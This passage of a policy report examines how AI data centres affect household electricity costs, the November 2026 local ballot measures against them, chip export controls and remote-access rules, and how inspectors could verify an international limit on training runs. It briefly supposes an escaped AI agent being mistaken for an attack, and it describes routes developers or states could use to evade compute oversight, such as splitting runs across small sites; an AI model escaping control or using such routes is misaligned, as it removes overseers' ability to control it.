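When a data centre needs stronger transmission lines, the grid operator often spreads the cost across the region according to past consumption. An unopened data centre has no past consumption, so existing customers pay first. Cornell University researchers studied four large American grids, where spending rose from $2 billion in 2020 to $34.2 billion in 2025, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026). Households caused just under $3.5 billion of the 2025 spending, but their bills covered more than $16 billion.

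Kantra reports in *AI data centers leave households paying billions in grid costs* that data centres caused $8.25 billion in grid costs and paid 38% of that. Customers in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio cover some of the rest by helping to pay for upgrades linked to data centres in Virginia.

Capacity costs spread even more widely, because PJM's auction pays every plant the same price and extra demand raises that price for everyone. July's auction totalled $16.4 billion, with the price at its cap of $325 per megawatt per day (PJM, 2026). Before the last four auctions, the yearly total ranged from $2.2 billion to $3.9 billion (mestes, *PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS*). PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion from those four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*).

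At the capped auction price, a household that draws 2 kilowatts when the grid is busiest would account for about $237 in costs a year. It may pay less, since some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price. Utilities can also divide the cost unevenly among homes, shops and factories, subject to review by state commissions.

The third risk is equipment built for a data centre that never opens. Utilities recover their fixed costs through the electricity they sell:

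average price = fixed costs ÷ kilowatt-hours sold + running cost per kilowatt-hour

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It then spends another $100 million a year on equipment to serve a data centre that will buy 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the data centre opens, the fixed cost falls to 9.2 cents for everybody. If it never opens, the other customers pay 11 cents. If the equipment costs $300 million a year instead, they pay 10.8 cents even when the data centre opens on time.

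Utilities received connection requests for at least 700 GW of data centres in 2025, according to EESI's *Data Center Resources*. Most of that capacity cannot be for real projects, but the requests are still prompting utilities to invest.

### What has happened to bills so far

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that data centres cut the average household's rates by about 6% between 2019 and 2024, a fall like the one in that example. Developers may prefer states with cheap power, so a plain comparison of states would mislead. To isolate the effect of data centres, they used the length of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947. This helps predict where data centres were built, and they argue that it does not otherwise affect electricity prices after accounting for population and economic output.

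That last assumption is hard to verify, since highways also attract factories and warehouses. The highway plan is also a fairly weak predictor of where data centres went, though a statistical test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. MIT researchers using data from 2010 to 2024 found that data centres did raise prices. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports that the increase was 5.6% at investor-owned utilities and that there was none at customer-owned cooperatives.

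In *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, Nordqvist (2026) describes a third estimate, which runs to 2025. It comes from a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper that links new data centres to an extra $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households, or about $1.50 a month for a home using 900 kilowatt-hours. This increase accounts for only about 4% of the total rise in household prices over five years. Industrial customers paid an extra $5.40 per megawatt-hour.

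These results give little support to the claim that data centres had sharply raised household bills nationwide by 2024. But the grid had spare capacity for much of that period, and Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse their result. There are already signs of this. According to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that growing demand generally went with lower rates, except in PJM's region. Virginia's price increases were close to the national average until 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that household prices there rose by more than 13% in the year to mid-2026, although that figure does not isolate the effect of data centres.

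Wholesale electricity prices respond faster than bills do. *Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas working paper (Kay, Reaser and Taylor 2026), models how data centres affect wholesale prices. According to EconoTimes, it estimates an increase of 6.9% nationwide by 2025 and 15% in northern Virginia, with the national figure reaching 12.3% by 2028. About half of the extra money goes to plants that would have run anyway and now earn more for the same electricity.

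In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the effect of adding 371 announced data-centre projects, totalling 38.9 GW, in Texas by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or almost $15 a month for a home using 900 kilowatt-hours a month. Higher wholesale prices would account for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. Allowing new gas plants near the data centres would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

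Kantra reports that the share of households spending more than 6% of their income on energy grew 76% more in rural areas than in cities. West Virginia and Ohio had some of the largest cost increases, and their residents were among the least likely to use generative AI.

### Making data centres pay

SPP, the grid operator for the central plains, proposes to limit how much of the cost of grid upgrades for a data centre other customers must share. Holland & Knight put the limit at $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, for each point where a customer takes power. The data centre would pay anything above the limit over a period of up to 40 years and provide financial security in case it leaves.

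For a 500 MW site that needs $100 million of upgrades, the first limit would be $250 million, so the $25 million limit applies. The region shares $25 million of the cost, and the site pays the other $75 million.

| Size of site | Upgrades needed | Shared across the region | Charged to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 500 MW | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |
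| 500 MW | $100 million | $25 million | $75 million |

The limit per megawatt matters only for sites smaller than 50 MW. The rule is therefore tougher on a very large data centre than on an ordinary factory, which is sensible. However, a developer might try to split a 500 MW campus into five connections that each need $20 million of upgrades. Unless SPP counted them together, the region would share the whole $100 million cost.

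New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, would assign upgrade costs directly to the large user, so the same site would pay the full $100 million, plus an exit fee if it left early. MISO proposes a standard cost-recovery agreement with financial security tied to the upgrades. FERC had criticised MISO's existing rules for lacking such an agreement, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs Midcontinent Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff* (2026). A standard contract helps most when a project fails, because the developer has already agreed to cover costs its neighbours would otherwise pay.

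States decide how to divide grid costs among retail customers. In 2025 Ohio's utility commission required new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests to the utility then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, which suggests that many applicants had never been serious.

California will have similar tariffs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data-centre bills on 21 September 2026. Mondaq's *Governor Signs Seven Data Center Bills* (2026) lists minimum payments, termination fees and responsibility for transmission upgrades among their requirements. The laws take effect in January 2027, but the state's utility commission still has to work out many of the details, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework for Data Centers* (2026).

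All these contracts cover the costs of lines and unused capacity much better than they cover increases in wholesale prices. If the Texas model is right, a data centre could pay for its entire transmission line and still cause about two-thirds of the increase in its neighbours' bills. Requiring it to add new power plants would help more, if it could buy the turbines.

Seven technology companies promised in March to pay for the new power generation and grid upgrades they need, under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Anthropic has separately promised to cover consumer price increases caused by its data centres. Neither promise is easy to check, because a household's bill doesn't show which customer pushed up the wholesale price.

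### How a site gets approved

Local governments usually use zoning to decide where data centres can go. In some zones data centres are allowed "by right", meaning officials must approve any plan that meets the written standards. In others, the developer needs a rezoning or special permit, which elected members can refuse after a public hearing.

California will now require at least an initial environmental study for every data-centre project, even where zoning allows the building by right, according to Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* (2026). Cities and counties keep their zoning powers.

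Residents often learn about a project late because developers commonly ask officials to sign confidentiality agreements during negotiations over land, power and taxes. Developers may also apply through a company with an unfamiliar name. This is commercially reasonable, since landowners would raise their prices for a famous buyer, but it can hide what the town will have to provide. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper to keep Google's water use secret. The city gave up a year later, and the records showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of its water.

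Many data centres use water because evaporation is a cheap way to cool chips. Dry cooling saves water but needs more electricity. Neighbours complain about the constant noise of cooling fans and the testing of backup generators. California's new laws require developers to disclose expected noise and to assess water supplies before a city or county issues a permit. Governor Newsom had vetoed a similar bill on water reporting the year before.

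### The November ballot measures

National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local ballot measures in ten states on 3 November, though other trackers counted a few more. Voters chose new limits in 40 of the 41. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters declined to require extra review of large industrial projects. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. It also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1.

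About half of the measures were in Ohio. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) describes several of them:

- In Wilmington, about 80% of voters rejected each of four zoning changes that would have allowed data centres on particular sites.
- Upper Sandusky banned data centres through its city charter, with nearly 77% in favour.
- Piqua banned them by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a Meta project the year before.

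Many measures elsewhere were narrower than a ban. The most common type capped a site's electricity demand, usually at 25 MW. Others paused approvals for as little as 180 days or required a public vote on large projects. According to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), one Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day (roughly what 300 homes use), and only another public vote can lift it.

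### Can courts or states override the votes?

Developers' best defence is usually the doctrine of vested rights, which lets them build under the rules that applied when they obtained approval. Meta's project in Piqua may therefore survive a ban that came a year after its approval. Some states also protect developers who have only submitted a complete application.

A challenge to the voters' right to decide would be harder to win, at least under the federal Constitution. In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld a rule in Eastlake, Ohio, that rezonings needed voters' approval. State law is a greater threat to that right because cities get their powers from the state. In 2015 Ohio's Supreme Court held that the city of Munroe Falls could not use its ordinances to block an oil and gas well that the state had permitted. A legislature that wanted data centres could create a state permit for them and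 try to override local bans in the same way.

The group Conserve Ohio wants to amend the state constitution in 2027 to prohibit data centres that draw more than 25 MW. The legislature could not repeal such an amendment by ordinary law. Federal law could still override it, and the largest AI campus planned in the state has a federal partner. OpenAI has secured 8 GW there, and the developers are building the campus with the US Department of Energy, according to UA.News' *US voters back data center restrictions in 40 votes*.

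### State moratoria

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a pause of up to a year on new data centres that need more than 50 MW. Large users had asked to connect more than 12 GW of demand to the state's grid, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). State officials are to use the pause to study the effects on the grid, water and air. Hochul also wants developers to contribute to grid upgrades, and the state is reconsidering its tax incentives.

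Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators in 14 states have introduced restrictions. In Ohio, Governor-elect Amy Acton proposes a "conditional moratorium", under which companies could build if they paid all their utility costs and employed only union labour.

A pause is useful if officials finish the rules before it ends, but otherwise it mostly sends projects elsewhere. Building a transmission line takes much longer than the year-long pause, so New York will probably have better rules by next summer but not much more grid capacity.

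### Jobs and tax revenue

Developers say that communities that refuse data centres give up jobs and tax revenue. The Cornell researchers estimate that each gigawatt supports about 15,000 jobs across the economy, including 2,700 directly linked to data centres. Most of the work on a data centre ends when construction does. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that a typical data centre employed about 1,500 people at the peak of construction and about 50 once it was running.

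Construction unions have a strong reason to support new projects, since a region that keeps building can employ their members for years. They also want conditions on wages and hiring, some of which California's new law provides. It requires projects that connect at high voltage to pay union-scale "prevailing" wages and use a trained workforce.

Tax revenue is a better reason for a town to accept a data centre than permanent jobs. A data centre full of expensive computers can pay a lot of property tax without adding children to the local schools. In five Virginia localities with established data centres, the auditors found that the industry's share of local revenue ranged from less than 1% to 31%.

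But states often give some of the money back by exempting the equipment from sales tax. According to Kantra, the Cornell team estimated that California gained $180 in workers' income for each dollar of incentives, and Virginia only $2. Even a high ratio doesn't show that the incentive attracted the data centre. States competing for the same project may all offer more than is needed to attract it, which is a good reason to set a common limit on exemptions.

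### What residents can decide

The November votes are a real form of democratic control. Residents stopped projects that well-funded companies wanted, and in Piqua they removed the officials who had approved one. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) describes an earlier vote in Monterey Park, California, where 86% of voters supported a ban that stopped a project almost ready for construction.

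Residents can vote only on the data centre building. A city council can regulate its height, noise and water use, but has no practical way to decide whether the computers inside process hospital records or train a model to design its successor. If one town turns a developer away, the developer can train the same model in another. Capital B reports that data centres are more likely to go to communities of colour, so refusals by well-organised towns could push projects towards places with less power to object.

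Caps on electricity demand could affect AI development if enough places adopted them. A 25 MW cap rules out a site the size of xAI's 300 MW Colossus. One city's cap would hardly matter to xAI, but a cap across Ohio would close a large market. It would also stop big data centres unrelated to frontier AI, and voters would be setting national technology policy through a land-use rule.

A town that refuses a data centre can still end up paying for it. If the project moves elsewhere in PJM's region, the town may share the cost of transmission upgrades and pay the higher capacity price without getting any of the tax revenue. Voters who care most about their bills have more influence through the state utility commission. About ten states elect their commissioners, and in November 2025 Georgia's voters replaced two of theirs after a campaign about rising electricity prices.

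## Chips and electricity as points of control

Towns can keep out a data centre, but national governments can control who gets the chips it needs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and most detailed proposals for a treaty on frontier AI rely on controlling the same chips.

### Why hardware

AI chips are physical objects with serial numbers, and very few companies can make them. This makes them easier to control than model weights, which anyone with access can copy, or training methods, which are only ideas. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe the production bottlenecks. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce the fast memory. Inspectors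 at a fairly small number of factories could therefore count nearly every new frontier AI chip.

Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but it located only about 15% of the total in specific buildings. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, which leaves almost 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. Epoch was looking for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence service could probably find more.

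Electricity use is a second way to detect large data centres. The company that supplies a centre's electricity knows how much it draws, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Power use does not show what the computers are doing, however. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, partly because, by a 2024 estimate, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI. That share had fallen to about two-thirds by 2025, but the paper's other objection still holds. Some large data centres run classified government networks, and few governments would let foreign inspectors into them.

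### What each tool can detect

The oldest tool is the export licence. A seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, and states who is buying the chips, where they will go and what they are for. The application can expose a forbidden buyer, but not an approved buyer who later resells the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways to check what happens before and after a sale. The table lists the main ones and two methods based on electricity and buildings.

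| Tool | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences and shipping documents | Declared sales to a forbidden buyer or country | Forged papers and resale |
| Customer checks | Hidden ownership by a restricted company | Little use after the sale |
| On-site inspections | Missing or replaced chips | Expensive, and companies can stage them |
| Response-time checks | Chips that have left an approved area | Cannot locate chips in transit or in storage |
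| Audits of cloud capacity | Large amounts of computing rented to one customer | The customer can use several providers |
| Power registry | Large users of grid electricity | No information on what the computers do |
| Satellites | Unregistered sites above about 10 MW | Smaller sites |

A response-time check locates a chip by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted server. The signals travel as light through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a message that goes to the chip and back within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled to Beijing would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying the secret key that identifies it. Avellar and Grunewald rate this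 method as highly effective and not invasive, though regulators do not yet use it.

Inspectors can test a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the chips at a site are fakes, an inspector who tests 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But reading the serial numbers is not enough. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro illegally sent servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

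BIS has few staff for this work. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They would have BIS rely more on exporters and on independent auditors accredited by the bureau, although no such accreditation system exists. The auditors would need protection from a conflict of interest that weakens other private audits, in which the inspected company pays the auditor.

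### What a 50-megawatt site can train

Power registries are usually meant for grid planning, but they could also help officials find large training runs. In November PJM asked FERC to approve rules for its new registry, which would identify every load of 50 MW or more at a single location, according to The Vanguard USA.

At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the figure for xAI's Colossus, a 50 MW site could hold about 33,000 chips. Suppose each can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak and achieves 40% of that in training. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site would perform:

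33,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That is just above the American states' compute threshold, but the match is a coincidence and depends on the assumptions. At 30% of peak speed, the total would be 8.6 × 10^25, slightly below the threshold. The calculation also assumes that every chip works on one training run for the whole period, whereas a 50 MW site may serve customers or store email and never train a model.

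Colossus's chips are no longer the newest. With hardware like that of Colossus 2, the same 50 MW would power the equivalent of about 42,000 H100s, enough for 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The next table starts from 43 MW, the power needed to complete exactly 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with the older chips. It assumes that computing per watt improves by 40% a year and that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months.

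| Years later | Power for the same run on newer chips | Power for the same ability with better algorithms too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 MW | 43 MW |
| 1 | 31 MW | 11 MW |
| 2 | 22 MW | 2.8 MW |
| 3 | 16 MW | 0.7 MW |

In the middle column, the run stays at the legal threshold but uses too little power to appear on PJM's registry. In the last column, the developer trains an equally capable model with less compute, so it also falls below the compute threshold. After two years the site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

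A developer can avoid the registry today by splitting the work between smaller sites. Two 25 MW sites linked by fibre could complete the original run in about 87 days if the link did not slow them down, and neither would be large enough to register. A single 25 MW site could do it in 174 days. Many of November's local ballot measures capped data centres at 25 MW, which could encourage developers to build sites of this size. An off-grid site might not appear on a grid operator's list.

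Comparing records of chip imports with records of power use would reveal more. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If a company had imported 10,000 Colossus-type chips, its site should need about 15 MW to run them all. If the site never drew more than 2 MW, most of the chips would be idle or somewhere else, and inspectors would have a reason to check it.

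### Chips for China

The United States has more experience than any other country in using chips to control AI, but its export rules target foreign rivals. They do not limit how much computing power an American company can use at home.

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, as Lau and colleagues report from licensing records that a House committee chairman released. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. The sellers had not shipped any of the chips by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

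If each of these chips needed as much power as one in Colossus, together they would draw about 1.3 GW, as much as Colossus 2. At the speed assumed above, they could together perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. The licensing system had recorded the buyers and quantities, so officials knew what they were approving, and better detection would not have changed the administration's deliberate decision.

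US authorities failed mainly by acting too slowly in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. They began investigating in 2024 whether it had diverted AI chips to China. Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the following month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision.

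The Commerce Department did not need to prove a crime before listing Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the listing and did not say that any took place. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Criminal investigators may want to avoid alerting a suspect, which could explain part of the delay in listing the company. But the department had not added any company to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

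Chris McGuire, a former White House export-control official, said the US blacklisting of Megaspeed would have almost no effect on the company's ability to buy Nvidia's AI chips. The listing lacks a designation that extends American control to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing matters for those chips because officials will now reject licence applications by default. Megaspeed may still be able to obtain less powerful chips.

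### Renting instead of buying

Chinese developers could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers computing provided to such a company's foreign subsidiaries.

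The rule measures computing in "total processing performance", or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The limit is 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the limit is far stricter than the thresholds in the frontier safety laws. It is low enough to affect companies that only fine-tune models or run them for customers. Such a cluster would draw only about 1.1 MW, so officials would have to find it through customer records rather than its electricity use.

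Suppliers must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers chips already installed if their use changes. Data centres that were already serving restricted customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

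The rule counts "linked" data centres together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads. This should stop a cloud company from presenting one large cluster as several smaller ones. But a customer could try to rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies, and no single company would see the total.

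The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. The rule formally repealed a Biden-era framework that the government had never enforced, including its control on exports of model weights. American export policy now focuses more on rented computing and less on the finished model, which someone could copy and run on chips outside US control.

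The legal basis for the rule is uncertain. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it this power. A court could reasonably ask why BIS supported a new law for a power it now claims to have already. The rule's best defence is that it regulates the supply and use of the chips themselves, which are clearly goods.

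The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

### The president and Nvidia's chief executive

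The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to control where chips end up. In 2025, US officials were reported to be investigating whether the Singapore-based company, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

On 17 November Nvidia's chairman said the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. Five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to company filings cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. President Trump took credit for the decision. In an interview covered by Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, he said his administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no national-security concerns.

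John Coffee, a corporate-law scholar quoted by Boyle, Green and Trentmann in *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump*, said the board seemed to be run "out of the hip pocket of the White House". The consequences for export control may be more serious, because officials investigating how Nvidia's chips reached China now know that the president personally backed its chief executive while the inquiries were still open. There is no public evidence that Trump interfered in the Megaspeed case, and Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed on the day Nvidia announced Huang's return. But House Democrats are examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Hardware controls are practical because they depend on a few companies, but those companies also have easy access to the people who enforce the rules.

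### The year-end defence bill

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the administration. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The final text was not yet public and Congress still had to pass it, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

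The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. That greatly weakens the argument that tracking might not be feasible, but regulators would need to test the software independently, because Nvidia loses sales if it reveals a problem.

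The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe a version that would make the ban permanent. It also has provisions against remote access, which could resolve the doubts about the November rule. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators have softened it so that companies such as ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

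### What governments have promised each other

Export controls work only while a rival cannot make enough good chips of its own, and they give it a strong reason to try. An agreement between the main AI powers could last longer, but no existing international arrangement limits how capable an AI system may become.

After a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue between the two countries. The channel could keep either country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But agreeing to talk does not oblige either country to limit training, admit inspectors or disclose what its laboratories are building.

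The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others. Both deal only with non-military uses of AI, and the panel's reports are supposed to be "non-prescriptive". Governments are not obliged to act on the reports.

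The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it once it is in force. When public authorities use AI, these countries must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess the risks, and give people a way to seek redress. They have more choice about how to deal with private companies. The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, and countries need not apply it to national security. It therefore leaves out much of the work that could lead to superintelligence. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but does not have to carry out its duties unless it ratifies it.

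### How inspectors could verify a limit on training

If the leading AI countries agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, each would first declare its AI chips and their locations. Inspectors would compare the declarations with sales and factory records, and follow every new chip from the factory to an approved data centre. Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections would help them look for undeclared sites.

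Inspectors would then have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use of existing models. In a large training run, thousands of chips continually exchange updates to the same model, while chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore let inspectors measure a site's power, heat and network traffic. It would also allow limits on how fast chips communicate, so that they could run a model but not easily train a large one.

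Inspectors could check permitted training using one of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten list. The developer declares the training run and saves copies of the model at different stages. Inspectors choose a stage at random, repeat that part of the training on trusted computers, and check that the result matches. If they found a discrepancy that the developer could not explain, they could shut the site down.

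Verification may still give very little warning if a country decides to leave the treaty. A country with a million H100s in approved data centres could expel the inspectors and perform 10^26 operations in about three days. It would need the data and software ready, and engineers would have to remove any limits on the chips' connections. A treaty that left large clusters intact would therefore depend heavily on making those limits slow to remove.

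### Cheating, secrecy and unequal burdens

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could keep control of declared chips and new production even if dangerous training eventually required much less compute. Hidden chips are the weak point. A country that concealed 10,000 H100s, about one in 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips, could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in roughly 290 days at a site near the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect. If a treaty had to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, a country could violate it with only about 290 chips and less than half a megawatt for 100 days. Inspectors could not search every building that uses that much power.

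Starting early would help, because countries would have fewer untracked chips to hide when a treaty begins. Nuclear inspectors faced a related problem in Iraq, which ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while they checked the sites it had declared. Governments then gave inspectors wider rights to look for undeclared sites. But AI training has become several times easier each year, unlike uranium enrichment, so AI inspectors would have to keep tightening their limits.

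Secrecy makes cooperation harder even for countries that intend to comply. An inspector who can read a model's code can also steal it, and a data centre may hold military or medical records. Measurements of power and network traffic reveal less, but they are less conclusive. Rerunning part of a training run is more reliable, but the trusted computers used for this would have to hold a copy of the developer's model. Both sides would need to examine the equipment closely enough to be sure the other had not hidden a way to spy through it.

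A limit on training would also affect countries unequally. The countries with the most chips would face the most inspections, but they would keep the models and expertise they already had. Others would give up the chance to catch up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar imbalance by offering countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers have not honored these commitments. An AI treaty might have to guarantee access to chips and existing models for permitted uses.

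Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls could test the tools that such a treaty would need. The technical lessons would apply to a treaty, but China has experienced these tools as a way to hold it back. China would be unlikely to accept location software that an American company wrote for American auditors, so the two governments would have to develop a version that both could inspect.

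## Proposals for new institutions

Congress could close some of the gaps in current law with amendments, such as a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Other gaps require a new institution, because nobody is now responsible for approving training runs or deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence. Most of the proposed institutions have precedents in other fields, and those precedents took from three weeks to half a century to establish.

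### A ban and a Department of AI

No American law limits how capable a model may become. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and immediately pause work on "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 operations or more. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

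Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get final approval before a public release. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution.

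The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could build a department. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, helped by staff it took over from older agencies. Even so, the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. Writing rules can take longer. The 16 federal rules that the Government Accountability Office examined in 2009 had taken about four years on average. A president could also prolong the pause by not nominating anyone to run the department, or end it early by appointing a secretary who wrote weak rules.

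The bill's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the American states'. Colossus 2 could perform that many operations in about four hours, so the pause would also stop a lot of ordinary commercial training. Developers could still make progress below the threshold as training became more efficient.

### Testing the definition

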